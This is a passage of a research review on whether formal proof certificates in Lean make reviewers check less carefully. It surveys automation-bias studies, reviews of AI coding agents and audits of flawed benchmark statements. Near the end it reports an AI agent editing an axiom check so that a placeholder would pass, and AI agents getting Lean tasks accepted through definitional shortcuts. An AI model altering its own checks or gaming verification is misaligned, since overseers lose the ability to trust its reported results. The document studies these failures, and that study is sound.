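2. The machine is usually right, so nothing bad happens. The person has saved effort at no visible cost and checks even less next time.
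3. The neglect shows only when the machine fails. The person then misses the failure or follows the wrong advice.
4. A failure that the person notices has the opposite effect, reducing trust and increasing checking.

The review found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected experts and teams, and the review concluded that training or instructions did not prevent it. That conclusion is a little too strong, because participants made about a third fewer commission errors when Skitka explained the errors to them. Workload matters because complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

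Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined what people do when they fail to catch a mistake. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, most of them with an aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 people followed it. Seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed but followed the diagnosis even though the readings plainly contradicted it.

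Those eleven spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the people who caught the error slowed down sharply. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that a reviewer opened the definitions file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked the definitions.

People in the same experiment also saved effort sensibly. Over time they stopped opening readings that were merely useful, but kept checking over 90% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Their checks were incomplete mainly on the most complex faults, where a proper check meant intervening in the system and watching what happened, and especially with the most highly automated aid. If reviewers behave similarly, they will keep reading a one-line theorem but skip the 40 definitions it depends on.

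For certificates, the second step of the account is harmless for proof steps, because neglecting them has no consequences. Neglecting a definition also has no visible consequences at first, since a wrong one may go unnoticed for years, but that was equally true before certificates existed. The account also implies that a certificate could help by reducing a reviewer's workload, as long as the time saved isn't filled with more papers.

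### Rare errors

Certificates also make errors rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among the people affected.

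This research fits document review better than the cockpit experiments do in one respect, which is that a formal statement, like a medical scan, stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this point about scans. Attention seems to matter here too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

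Whether a certificate triggers the effect depends on which errors count as targets. In the worked count, 100 of 1,000 outputs had a proof error and 40 had a statement error. If no output had both, the share of outputs with an error falls from 14% to 4% once every proof has passed the kernel. A referee looking for any error would find far fewer. But statement errors are as common as before, so the referee should miss more of them only if frequent proof errors had been keeping the referee alert.

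*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that suggests otherwise. Adding common targets to a search did not help people find the rare ones, nor did making them respond more slowly or having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on whether people were right, but it also produced more false alarms. If referees resemble these searchers, taking away the proof errors should do little harm by itself. The comparison is loose, though, because spotting a weapon in an X-ray is a different skill from noticing that a definition is too weak.

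### Programmers who oversee AI agents

Programmers who supervise AI coding agents are a closer match, because they judge finished work that has already passed an automatic check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. The researchers planned the agent's mistakes so that each set of three tasks included one correct program, one with a defect that made the checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed.

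The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. The study is more relevant to certificates than the older experiments because the checks were right about what they covered and the silent defects lay outside it. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

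In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than trust the checks. In 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 cases they investigated risks tied to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they did not recognize what the evidence meant.

In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would reveal nothing, but a useful check would be to enter a charge and an equal refund, which would expose the fault immediately because the balance should be zero. Much like testing a specification with a deliberately bad output, this check works only if the reviewer has thought about what could be wrong.

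Programming skill seems to matter, although the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This difference does not prove that slow reading helps, because repairing a defect also takes time.

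One participant described spreading directly, saying of the test cases and the pre-merge check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example did not test one of the requirements, tested that requirement, and found the fault, which is what a shift would look like. But no group reviewed the same defects without a passing check, so the study cannot show that the checks made anyone less careful.

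Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, did make a comparison of that kind, though with an AI model as the reviewer. In a pilot, they gave the model 30 pairs, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Working alone, the model judged 10 pairs correctly. With a list of facts about the code from an analysis tool, it got 11. With those facts presented as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6, because it called more functions safe once it had worked through the list. The model's inattention spread from the items on the list to everything else. This is one small test of one model, but it matters if journals or companies start using AI to review formal statements.

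Their main study, with 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations, is less relevant to certificates. Fabricated assurances that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. But a sound certificate contains no false assurances about what it covers, and the true evidence in the study barely changed accuracy.

Outside the laboratory, programmers describe both skimming and deliberately shifting their checking to a different stage of the work. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who review an agent's plan before it writes code. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or approving them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that constant confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another spent less than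 five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, so that person would seem careless if judged only by how quickly they approved plans.

Felder and colleagues also cite data from real use. In one deployment, engineers approved 82% of the plans that an agent produced, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many plans deserved approval. In another study, as reviewers saw more code changes from agents, approvals rose and line-by-line comments fell. Either complacency among reviewers or improvement in the agents could explain that pattern.

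WAYPOINT is an interface that lists a plan's assumptions and acceptance criteria so that the programmer can challenge each one. In a test with 16 developers, more of their interventions concerned the software's required behavior and how to verify it, and fewer concerned the plan's presentation, than with ordinary planning tools. Reviews also took longer. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest sign that people can redirect their effort when an interface prompts them to, but it did not measure whether they caught more faults.

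### Seeing failures and judging first

People check more carefully after seeing a system fail. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed an aid's wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more likely to rely on it without proper checks. In their own second experiment, with 88 students, failures affected people more strongly than a run of successes.

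The effect of seeing a visible failure may fade quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. Across all the tasks, people caught about 39% of silent defects before seeing a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

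If the short-lived effect is real, requiring a certificate might make referees pay less attention to the definitions, even though nothing about the definitions has changed. A gap in a proof used to remind a referee that the author makes mistakes. With a certificate required, the author has to repair the gap before submitting, so the referee never sees it.

Feedback is a possible substitute. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better and recognized more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the gain. A proof library could try something similar by planting faulty statements among those awaiting review and telling reviewers which ones they missed. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*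 found that inserting catch trials was no more sensitive than double screening, which gives some reason for caution.

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Liu and Gao cite research showing that this makes people rely less on an AI's recommendation. That research concerned advice that could be wrong, so it does not show that the method would help with definitions that a correct certificate doesn't cover.

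Reviewers of Lean proofs could apply the same idea when they use comparator by writing the expected statement from the paper before they open the author's code. They would then have to decide what each term should mean. If they copied the statement from the author's file instead, comparator would confirm a match even if they had never thought about the definitions.

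## Experiments on people judging specifications and "verified" labels

Spending more time on formal statements helps only if reviewers can recognize a bad one. Researchers have tested how well people judge such statements, mostly using short specifications for programs and robots, and people have done fairly poorly. A few researchers have also tested how people respond to the word "verified".

### Judging assertions about Python functions

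Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers small specifications written by language models. Two-thirds were professional developers. Each specification was an assertion, a condition on a function's output that makes Python stop with an error if the output violates it. The researchers took 26 functions from a standard coding benchmark and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Participants saw the code, its documentation and one assertion, usually with an English comment explaining it. They were to assume the code was right and decide whether the assertion described it accurately.

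Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted who did better.

Suppose reviewers with these success rates examined the 1,000 outputs in the earlier worked count, 40 of which had a wrong statement. They would flag about 20 of those 40, but also about 250 of the 960 good ones. More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, so authors would soon learn to ignore the flags.

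One function in the experiment, "common", returns a sorted list of the distinct elements that two lists share. Its incorrect assertion keeps every entry of the first input that also occurs in the second input and occurs exactly once in the output, sorts those entries, and requires the output to equal the resulting list. Only 10% of the people who judged this assertion saw that it was wrong, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function as correct.

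| First list | Second list | Output | Is the output right? | List the assertion builds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | Yes | [2, 3] | Accepts |
| [1, 1, 2] | [1, 4] | [1] | Yes | [1, 1] | Rejects |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [ ] | No | [ ] | Accepts |

The second row shows the fault that Kaufman and Murali describe, where the assertion keeps both copies of 1 and rejects a right answer. The third row is arguably worse, because a program that always returns the empty list passes on every input. No entry occurs in an empty output, so the assertion keeps nothing. A language model made almost the same mistake in the benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues built, and Lean accepted the proof.

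The first row comes from the function's documentation. Neither of the two examples there has a repeated entry in the first list, so a programmer who tried them would have seen the assertion pass both times.

To find out how people miss such faults, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions. Many looked for a part of the assertion to match each part of the documentation. This works well when a requirement is missing, and one participant noticed at once that an assertion never checked whether its inputs were integers. The method works badly on "common", whose documentation asks for sorted, unique elements shared by both lists, because the faulty assertion has a part that seems to correspond to each requirement and the error lies in how the parts combine.

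Participants also tended to look for a counterexample only after they had become suspicious. They judged an assertion wrong in 29 of the 50 responses and used a failing example in 18 of those, but in 14 of the 18 the example confirmed a doubt they already had. People may therefore never test a faulty assertion that looks fine at first glance. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 responses and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the errors, since people probably fall back on it when a problem is hard.

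For a function called "match_parens", however, most participants rejected the correct assertion, and only 18% recognized it as right. Each assertion received only about 14 answers, so the figures for single functions are rough, but this one suggests that confusing logic can lead people to reject correct assertions as well as accept incorrect ones.

### Comments that raise confidence

English comments gave no overall benefit, even when they described the assertion exactly. Kaufman and Murali had predicted that good comments would help. Participants who saw comments that left out part of the assertion were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment. The researchers do not treat that gap as a firm result, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Incomplete comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

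This matters for reviews of Lean code, where a short English description often appears above a long definition. A description that is true but incomplete could make a reviewer more confident without making them better informed.

In this experiment, an assertion counted as "correct" if it never rejected a right output, even if it also accepted wrong ones. For example, the correct assertion for "common" requires every element of the output to occur in both lists, in order and without repeats, and the empty list also satisfies this. The 49% figure therefore doesn't directly estimate how often reviewers would miss a fault in a certified result. A certificate can expose a specification that is too strict, so once a result has one, specifications that accept too much are the greater danger.

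Kaufman and Murali separately measured people's sense of that danger by asking them how fully each assertion captured the function's behavior. For correct assertions, the ratings rose slightly with the share of artificially introduced bugs that the assertion would catch (rank correlation 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but a correlation that low is weak support for relying on that intuition.

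No participant saw a certificate, so the experiment measures people's ability to judge assertions and cannot show whether a certificate makes them check less carefully. People who correctly rejected a faulty assertion spent longer on it than people who accepted it (123 seconds versus 97), but they may have spent the extra time working out a counterexample.

### Reading temporal logic

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested people on specifications that accept too much. Participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a set of rules for the blue team. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about time such as "stay out of this area between steps 3 and 8" or "reach that area by step 10". Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, whether no plan could satisfy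 them, or whether some plan could satisfy them and still lose.

Both kinds of invalid rules have counterparts in proofs. If no plan can satisfy the rules, the claim that every permitted plan wins is vacuously true. If a losing plan can satisfy them, the specification is too weak, like one that lets a sorting program return an empty list.

The 62 participants judged 30 cases each, were paid for each right answer, and averaged 45% correct. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The scoring was strict, because participants who saw that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit. The pattern of mistakes is still worrying, because people were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose.

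Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped searching once they had found a winning plan. That would explain the pattern, since one winning plan shows only that the rules permit success. A reviewer who wants to show that the rules guarantee success has to search for a plan that obeys every rule and still fails, and keep searching after the first few attempts find none.

People who reported more familiarity with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

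The researchers also presented some specifications in English and others as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. This and the results on comments give some reason for caution about tools that translate formal statements back into English. Translation spares readers the difficulty of the symbols, but they still have to think of the bad case. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, offer some help with this by highlighting the lines of an English rendering that seem most likely to depart from the user's request.

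Trained readers do better on easier tasks. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic, a related language without exact times. Siu and colleagues report that these participants translated formulas into English fairly well but made many mistakes translating English into formulas, such as adding or dropping an "always" or an "eventually". They were also mostly right about whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, which is much easier than deciding whether every permitted sequence leads to a win. When Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the answers, they found that participants had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with sequences that satisfied it.

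Older experiments used Z, a specification language based on set theory. In one that Siu and colleagues summarize, students in a verification course were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. In another, years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

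Mathlib's maintainers have years of experience with their own definitions, so they may well do far better than any of these groups. Still, the case for moving review to statements depends on people being able to judge them, and researchers have rarely tested whether they can. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as understandable to humans, and none had tried its specifications on anyone but its own authors.

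### A "verified" label on a financial adviser

In 2021, Carreira, Mendes and colleagues pointed out in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* that nobody had studied how formal verification affects people's use of software. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues ran an experiment on this question with 520 people recruited online in Germany, reported in *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025).

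Participants imagined they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser to invest. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers. Three were versions of an automated adviser: one with no information about its quality, one with a certificate from the well-known German testing organization TÜV, and one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth was a human adviser with professional certification.

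| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Automated, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Automated, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust, mistrust and perceived dependability hardly differed among the three automated advisers. Investments did not differ significantly either, whether compared by mean (p = 0.54) or by rank (p = 0.42). The paper asks in its subtitle whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and its discussion emphasizes the €15,000 gap between medians. But people tended to pick round numbers, so a median can shift a lot when only a few people choose differently. A rough calculation from the overall spread of investments suggests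 that the effect of verification on the mean, compared with no information, was between −€3,000 and +€12,000. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a moderate effect, but it provides little evidence for one.

The label did make people think they understood the adviser better, with a clear difference between the verified version and the one with no information. Participants had learned only that someone had proved the software correct and that it would reliably deliver the results it should. Nobody tested whether they actually understood it better. As with the incomplete comments on Python assertions, a little reassuring information may have made people feel they understood.

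The adviser's returns affected participants' trust far more than proof did. At the end, each participant learned that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. Trust was much higher after a gain, and dependability ratings averaged 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 after a loss. Yet the text had named market conditions as one reason for the outcome, and a proof that an adviser respects its client's preferences can't show whether markets will rise. Tausch and colleagues had expected the verified adviser to lose more trust than the others after a loss, but found no clear sign of that.

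These participants had no code or specification to inspect, so they could not have neglected to check it, as a reviewer might. The study is some evidence against the fear that ordinary people will treat "formally verified" as a guarantee of everything. However, the money was imaginary, and many participants had probably never seen the term before. Mathematicians and engineers know what a proof is, so the term may affect them differently.

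### Students who had to check the meaning

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) analyzed sessions with 23 students from an advanced linear algebra course who had written the proofs themselves. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. The LeanSide system translates a student's handwritten or typed proof into Lean, checks each step, and shows its interpretation of the step in English. A green mark means that Lean accepted the step.

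When LeanSide marked a whole proof as verified, students who had been unsure of the proof did not immediately become more confident. One student, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, called the result "surprising". Students became more confident after they had gone through the steps and confirmed that the system's version of each matched what they had meant. Good reviewers should likewise treat a certificate as informative only after they have checked what it certifies.

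The check was necessary because the system sometimes changed a student's meaning. It mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The rate was higher for incorrect steps partly because some errors cannot even be stated in Lean. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the dimensions no longer matched. The system tended to fix the error without reporting it, so Lean verified a step the student had not written.

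Students caught most of these mistranslations, agreeing with expert judges on 83% of them. In 11 rounds of revision, they found their own mistake by noticing that the system's version differed from theirs. But the researchers also describe three cases in which a student overlooked a mistranslated step that had a green mark. Students usually went first to the steps with error messages and spent the next round unproductively. These are small but direct examples of a passing check drawing students' attention away from what had been checked.

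The students' catch rate is probably higher than most reviewers would achieve. After each round of feedback, a researcher asked the students whether every translation represented what they meant, and few reviewers get that prompt. The students also knew what they had intended, whereas a referee has to work it out from a paper. The finding about confidence comes from interviews and individual ratings, with no comparison group that saw the verdict without the translations.

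LeanSide requires students to confirm the meaning of every step before they can submit. Most students did this only at the end, after all the error messages were gone. Guo and colleagues considered asking for confirmation before showing any verdict, but worried that students would find it tedious. The tedium might be worthwhile for a referee who reads a paper once.

Seeing the Lean code helped few students. Twenty of the 23 said they found it useful to know the code existed but got nothing they needed from reading it. One of the other three learned from the code's comments that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0. The step was formally correct, but not for the reason the student had in mind.

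### AI reviewers and reassuring notes

AI models that review code also accept reassurance too easily. Liu and Gao tested both false assurances, which made AI reviewers miss vulnerabilities, and false alarms that a repaired function lacked a safety check. One model's accuracy on repaired functions was 67% with true notes about the same operations and 79% with false alarms, because the model looked for the missing check and found it. On average, seven other models also followed false assurances more than false alarms. Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help, but having a model test each note against the code in a separate step raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model and by less for another. The comments and description submitted with a Lean certificate may also contain false assurances that the definitions are standard, so an AI reviewer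 should test each such claim separately before giving an overall verdict.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly shown a certificate to some reviewers, withheld it from others and recorded what each group inspected. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Viverra*, where they asked crowdworkers multiple-choice questions about C programs written by AI. Some workers saw only the program, while others also saw comments stating facts that an automatic checker had verified. More people answered correctly with the comments on eight of the ten questions. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, 40% answered correctly without the comments and 100% with them.

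However, Wu and colleagues built each question around one of the verified facts, so workers who saw the comments could often read the answer from them. No group saw the same comments without verification. The researchers did not record which parts of the program people read or test whether they noticed faults elsewhere, and they do not say whether they assigned workers at random. They warn that verified facts about part of a program may lead users to believe that the whole program is correct, and a proper experiment should test for this mistake.

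Such an experiment could give qualified reviewers a set of submissions, each with an informal claim, a formal statement with its definitions, and a valid proof. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would also see the record of a successful check. The rest would be told that no record was available and would have no way to run the checker. Some submissions would contain a planted fault that the kernel cannot catch, such as a hypothesis that can never be true.

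Reviewers should be free to stop when they like. If everyone had to work for an hour, those with a certificate would have to spend the saved time on something, which would push them towards a shift. The researchers would log which files people open and for how long, but the main result would be the share of planted faults each group finds. They would also count how often each group objects to a sound statement, since a group could find more faults by rejecting more of everything. A third group could see the certificate and a list of what it leaves open, to test whether better presentation prevents a lapse.

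The number of judgements needed depends on how much a certificate reduces the share of faults that reviewers find. If reviewers without a certificate find half of the planted faults, the experiment would need about 55 judgements of faulty statements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%, and about 385 to detect a fall to 40%. Both numbers should be somewhat higher in practice, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Kaufman and Murali collected about 720 usable answers, half of them on faulty assertions. An experiment of that size with two groups could detect a fall from 50% to about 35%, but would probably miss anything smaller.

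## Audits of formal statements that passed the checker

Careless reviewing does more harm when more faulty statements reach the reviewers. Researchers have estimated how many do by auditing statements that a proof assistant or verifier had already accepted. An audit shows how many faults remained, but usually not whether earlier reviewers overlooked them or never read the statements. Most audits cover benchmarks (sets of problems for testing AI systems), and someone translating thousands of exercises for one may take less care than a mathematician formalizing a new theorem.

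### Five Lean benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five benchmarks that developers use to test AI provers in Lean. Each problem pairs an English statement with a formal one and leaves the proof to the AI. Lean had accepted the formal statements as well-formed.

The researchers ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of the five benchmarks. Some checkers try to prove that a statement is defective, by searching small values for a counterexample or by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses. Others look for operations that Lean defines differently from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers. When a statement divides by b, a checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero, and warns if it can't.

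The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of the defect. Neither total is an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions. Many warnings are also harmless. The researchers labelled 55 warnings by hand, and 13 of these were about statements that did contain the necessary condition, in a form the checker had not recognized. The table shows selected versions of each benchmark.

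| Benchmark and version | Problems | All findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's corrected version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench looks far worse than the rest because the checkers counted 199 axioms in its problem files as defects, half of the 398 they certified. These axioms are a serious flaw in a test, since an AI could cite one instead of proving anything, but they are not mistranslations.

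FormalMath gives a more useful figure, about one certified defect per 40 problems, because people had already reviewed its statements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that automatic filtering rejected most of the AI translations that Lean had accepted for this benchmark, and that experts then removed further errors. The reviewers still missed faults that a simple program could prove. The true number of faults is probably higher, since the programs that find these faults never compare a formal statement with the original English problem.

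The falling counts for miniF2F and ProofNet show that people also found and repaired faults after release. That is encouraging, but benchmarks get unusual scrutiny because many AI systems attempt every problem and people notice suspiciously easy proofs.

A problem from CombiBench shows how small a fault can be. An infinite word made of the letters a and b has minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that at least n finite words U are "ubiquitous", meaning that Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. To express that N is minimal, the formal statement required that no number smaller than N be a period.

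Zero is smaller than N, and every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places changes nothing. So no word can meet the requirement, and the theorem is vacuously true. An AI prover can derive the contradiction in a few lines without mentioning ubiquitous words. Excluding 0 fixes the statement, and the current version of CombiBench has a corrected one. A reviewer who tested the old statement on the word aabaab…, with n = 1 and N = 3, would try periods 1 and 2 and could easily forget 0.

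Other faults make a statement false. In one problem, a quantity on day t is t² − 12t + 180, and the solver has to find the day when it equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the formal version uses natural numbers, so 4 − 24 becomes 0, the total is 180, and the statement can't be proved.

Other statements are too weak. One exercise asks for a proof that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p dividing the order of the group.) The formal version omits both conditions on p, so a proof can take p = 1 and use the subgroup containing only the identity, which is always normal. A miniF2F statement of an Olympiad problem includes the inequality to be proved but omits the second half of the question, which asks when the two sides are equal.

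Statements that can't be proved lower test scores, while statements that are too weak raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects and ran two AI provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which had no proofs, but one solved 3 of the corrected statements and the other solved 2. Success rates fell when the researchers used the version of ProofNet with its weak statements repaired.

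Auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a ProofNet statement about linear maps for omitting the textbook's condition that the vector space is finite-dimensional, and they say the theorem needs it. The theorem holds without that condition because Lean's axiom of choice implies that every subspace of any vector space has a complement. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise. A careful reader comparing the two texts would notice the difference but could still wrongly conclude that the formal statement is flawed.

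### Proofs that rest on a placeholder

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) tested three AI provers on four benchmarks. One prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had 128 attempts at each of 659 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition and appeared to solve 44. All 44 Lean proofs compiled, and a scan for the placeholder "sorry" found nothing. The paper's audit, which Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, rejected 19 of them.

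The prover had used "apply?", a command that searches the library for a lemma that fits. In some versions of Lean, this command could leave a placeholder in the proof without triggering the usual warning. When Bodla and Yang had Lean list the axioms behind each proof, they found that 19 of the 44 depended on the placeholder.

The 43% figure comes from one prover on one benchmark and should not be generalized to all AI-written Lean proofs. The other two provers produced no fake proofs, and this one produced none that compiled on the other three benchmarks. With a simpler search and the same number of attempts, 8 of its 18 apparent solutions failed the audit. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. The axiom list exposed every case that the researchers removed, so a reviewer only needs to run the command or check that somebody has.

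The axiom list does not reveal a shortcut in a definition. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a swarm of AI research agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through such a shortcut.

The axiom list also doesn't show an unproved assumption if an author writes it as a hypothesis of the theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026), on a result in quantum complexity theory, describes such a case. The team had left one premise unproved and turned it into an explicit hypothesis. The automatic axiom check could not flag it in that form, so the team relied on other checks and on mathematical review for assumptions of this kind. Later, an AI agent working on a failing build edited the axiom check to tolerate the placeholder. An audit caught the change after 14 minutes. This suggests that reviewers should also look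 at who can edit the checks.

### Research formalizations

For research mathematics, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases, though there are some counts, such as the number of OpenAI papers whose Lean code omits the main theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a formalization in kinetic theory, the study of large numbers of moving particles, in which a statement referred to a class of test functions. As defined, the class contained only the zero function, so the statement held trivially. Lean accepted the statement, and a human reviewer caught the problem.

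In another case, described by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Checked lemmas can mislead as well. *ProofVMM* (2026) audits a contribution to an online proving platform that came with 21 lemmas accepted by Lean's kernel. None of them supported the target theorem, which remained unproved, but someone counting lemmas would have thought the project nearly finished. The audit also shows how Lean's conventions can mislead. Lean accepts a proof that 12 to the power 1/7 equals 1 because it treats 1/7 as division of natural numbers, which gives 0.

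These cases show that the faults in benchmarks also occur in research, but they don't show how often. To estimate that, experts would have to take a random sample of formalized research papers and compare every formal headline statement with the paper.

### AI-written program specifications

Researchers have better figures for software, because they can test a specification by running it on examples. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, using Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The researchers converted the specifications into runnable code and, much as in Lahiri's test, checked whether each one accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. They also checked whether it accepted valid inputs and rejected invalid ones.

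The test cases included "hacks", inputs that contestants had written to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed faults that the official tests missed. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test.

One of their examples is a program that finds the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the leftmost 20 is at position 1, counting from zero. A specification that only requires the element at the returned position to be 20 also accepts position 3.

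In results from May 2026, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models succeeded on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. The leading models often failed on problems for which current agents can write correct code. Some failures were specifications that reject correct outputs, and these would rarely come with a certificate. Newer models may well do better.

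A specification that rejects valid inputs is easier to satisfy, because the program has to work in fewer cases. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme example, a specification that got perfect scores on tests of its output conditions but accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle. Reviewers should therefore check what a specification assumes about inputs as carefully as what it promises about outputs.

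Nair and colleagues also tried to measure how often AI-written specifications are wrong, using 350 existing Lean tasks and four setups of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 189 of the tasks, Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of the specifications as well-formed. When the researchers tested how those specifications behaved, 185 of 756 attempts passed, 469 did not, and 102 produced no result. But 357 of the 469 had errors in the testing software, and the evidence for the other 112 was too thin to confirm a fault. A failed test therefore doesn't always mean a bad specification, and the study gives no error rate.

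One of the existing tasks turned out to have a faulty reference answer. The task was to compute the area of a triangle from its base a and height h. The reference specification requires

a = 0 → (result = 0 and (a ≠ 0 → 2 · result / a = h)).

The whole condition applies only when the base is zero. For a triangle with base 2 and height 3, the area should be 3, but the reference also accepts 999. The AI's specification correctly required a·h/2 for nonnegative sides. A benchmark that compared the two would mark the AI as wrong.

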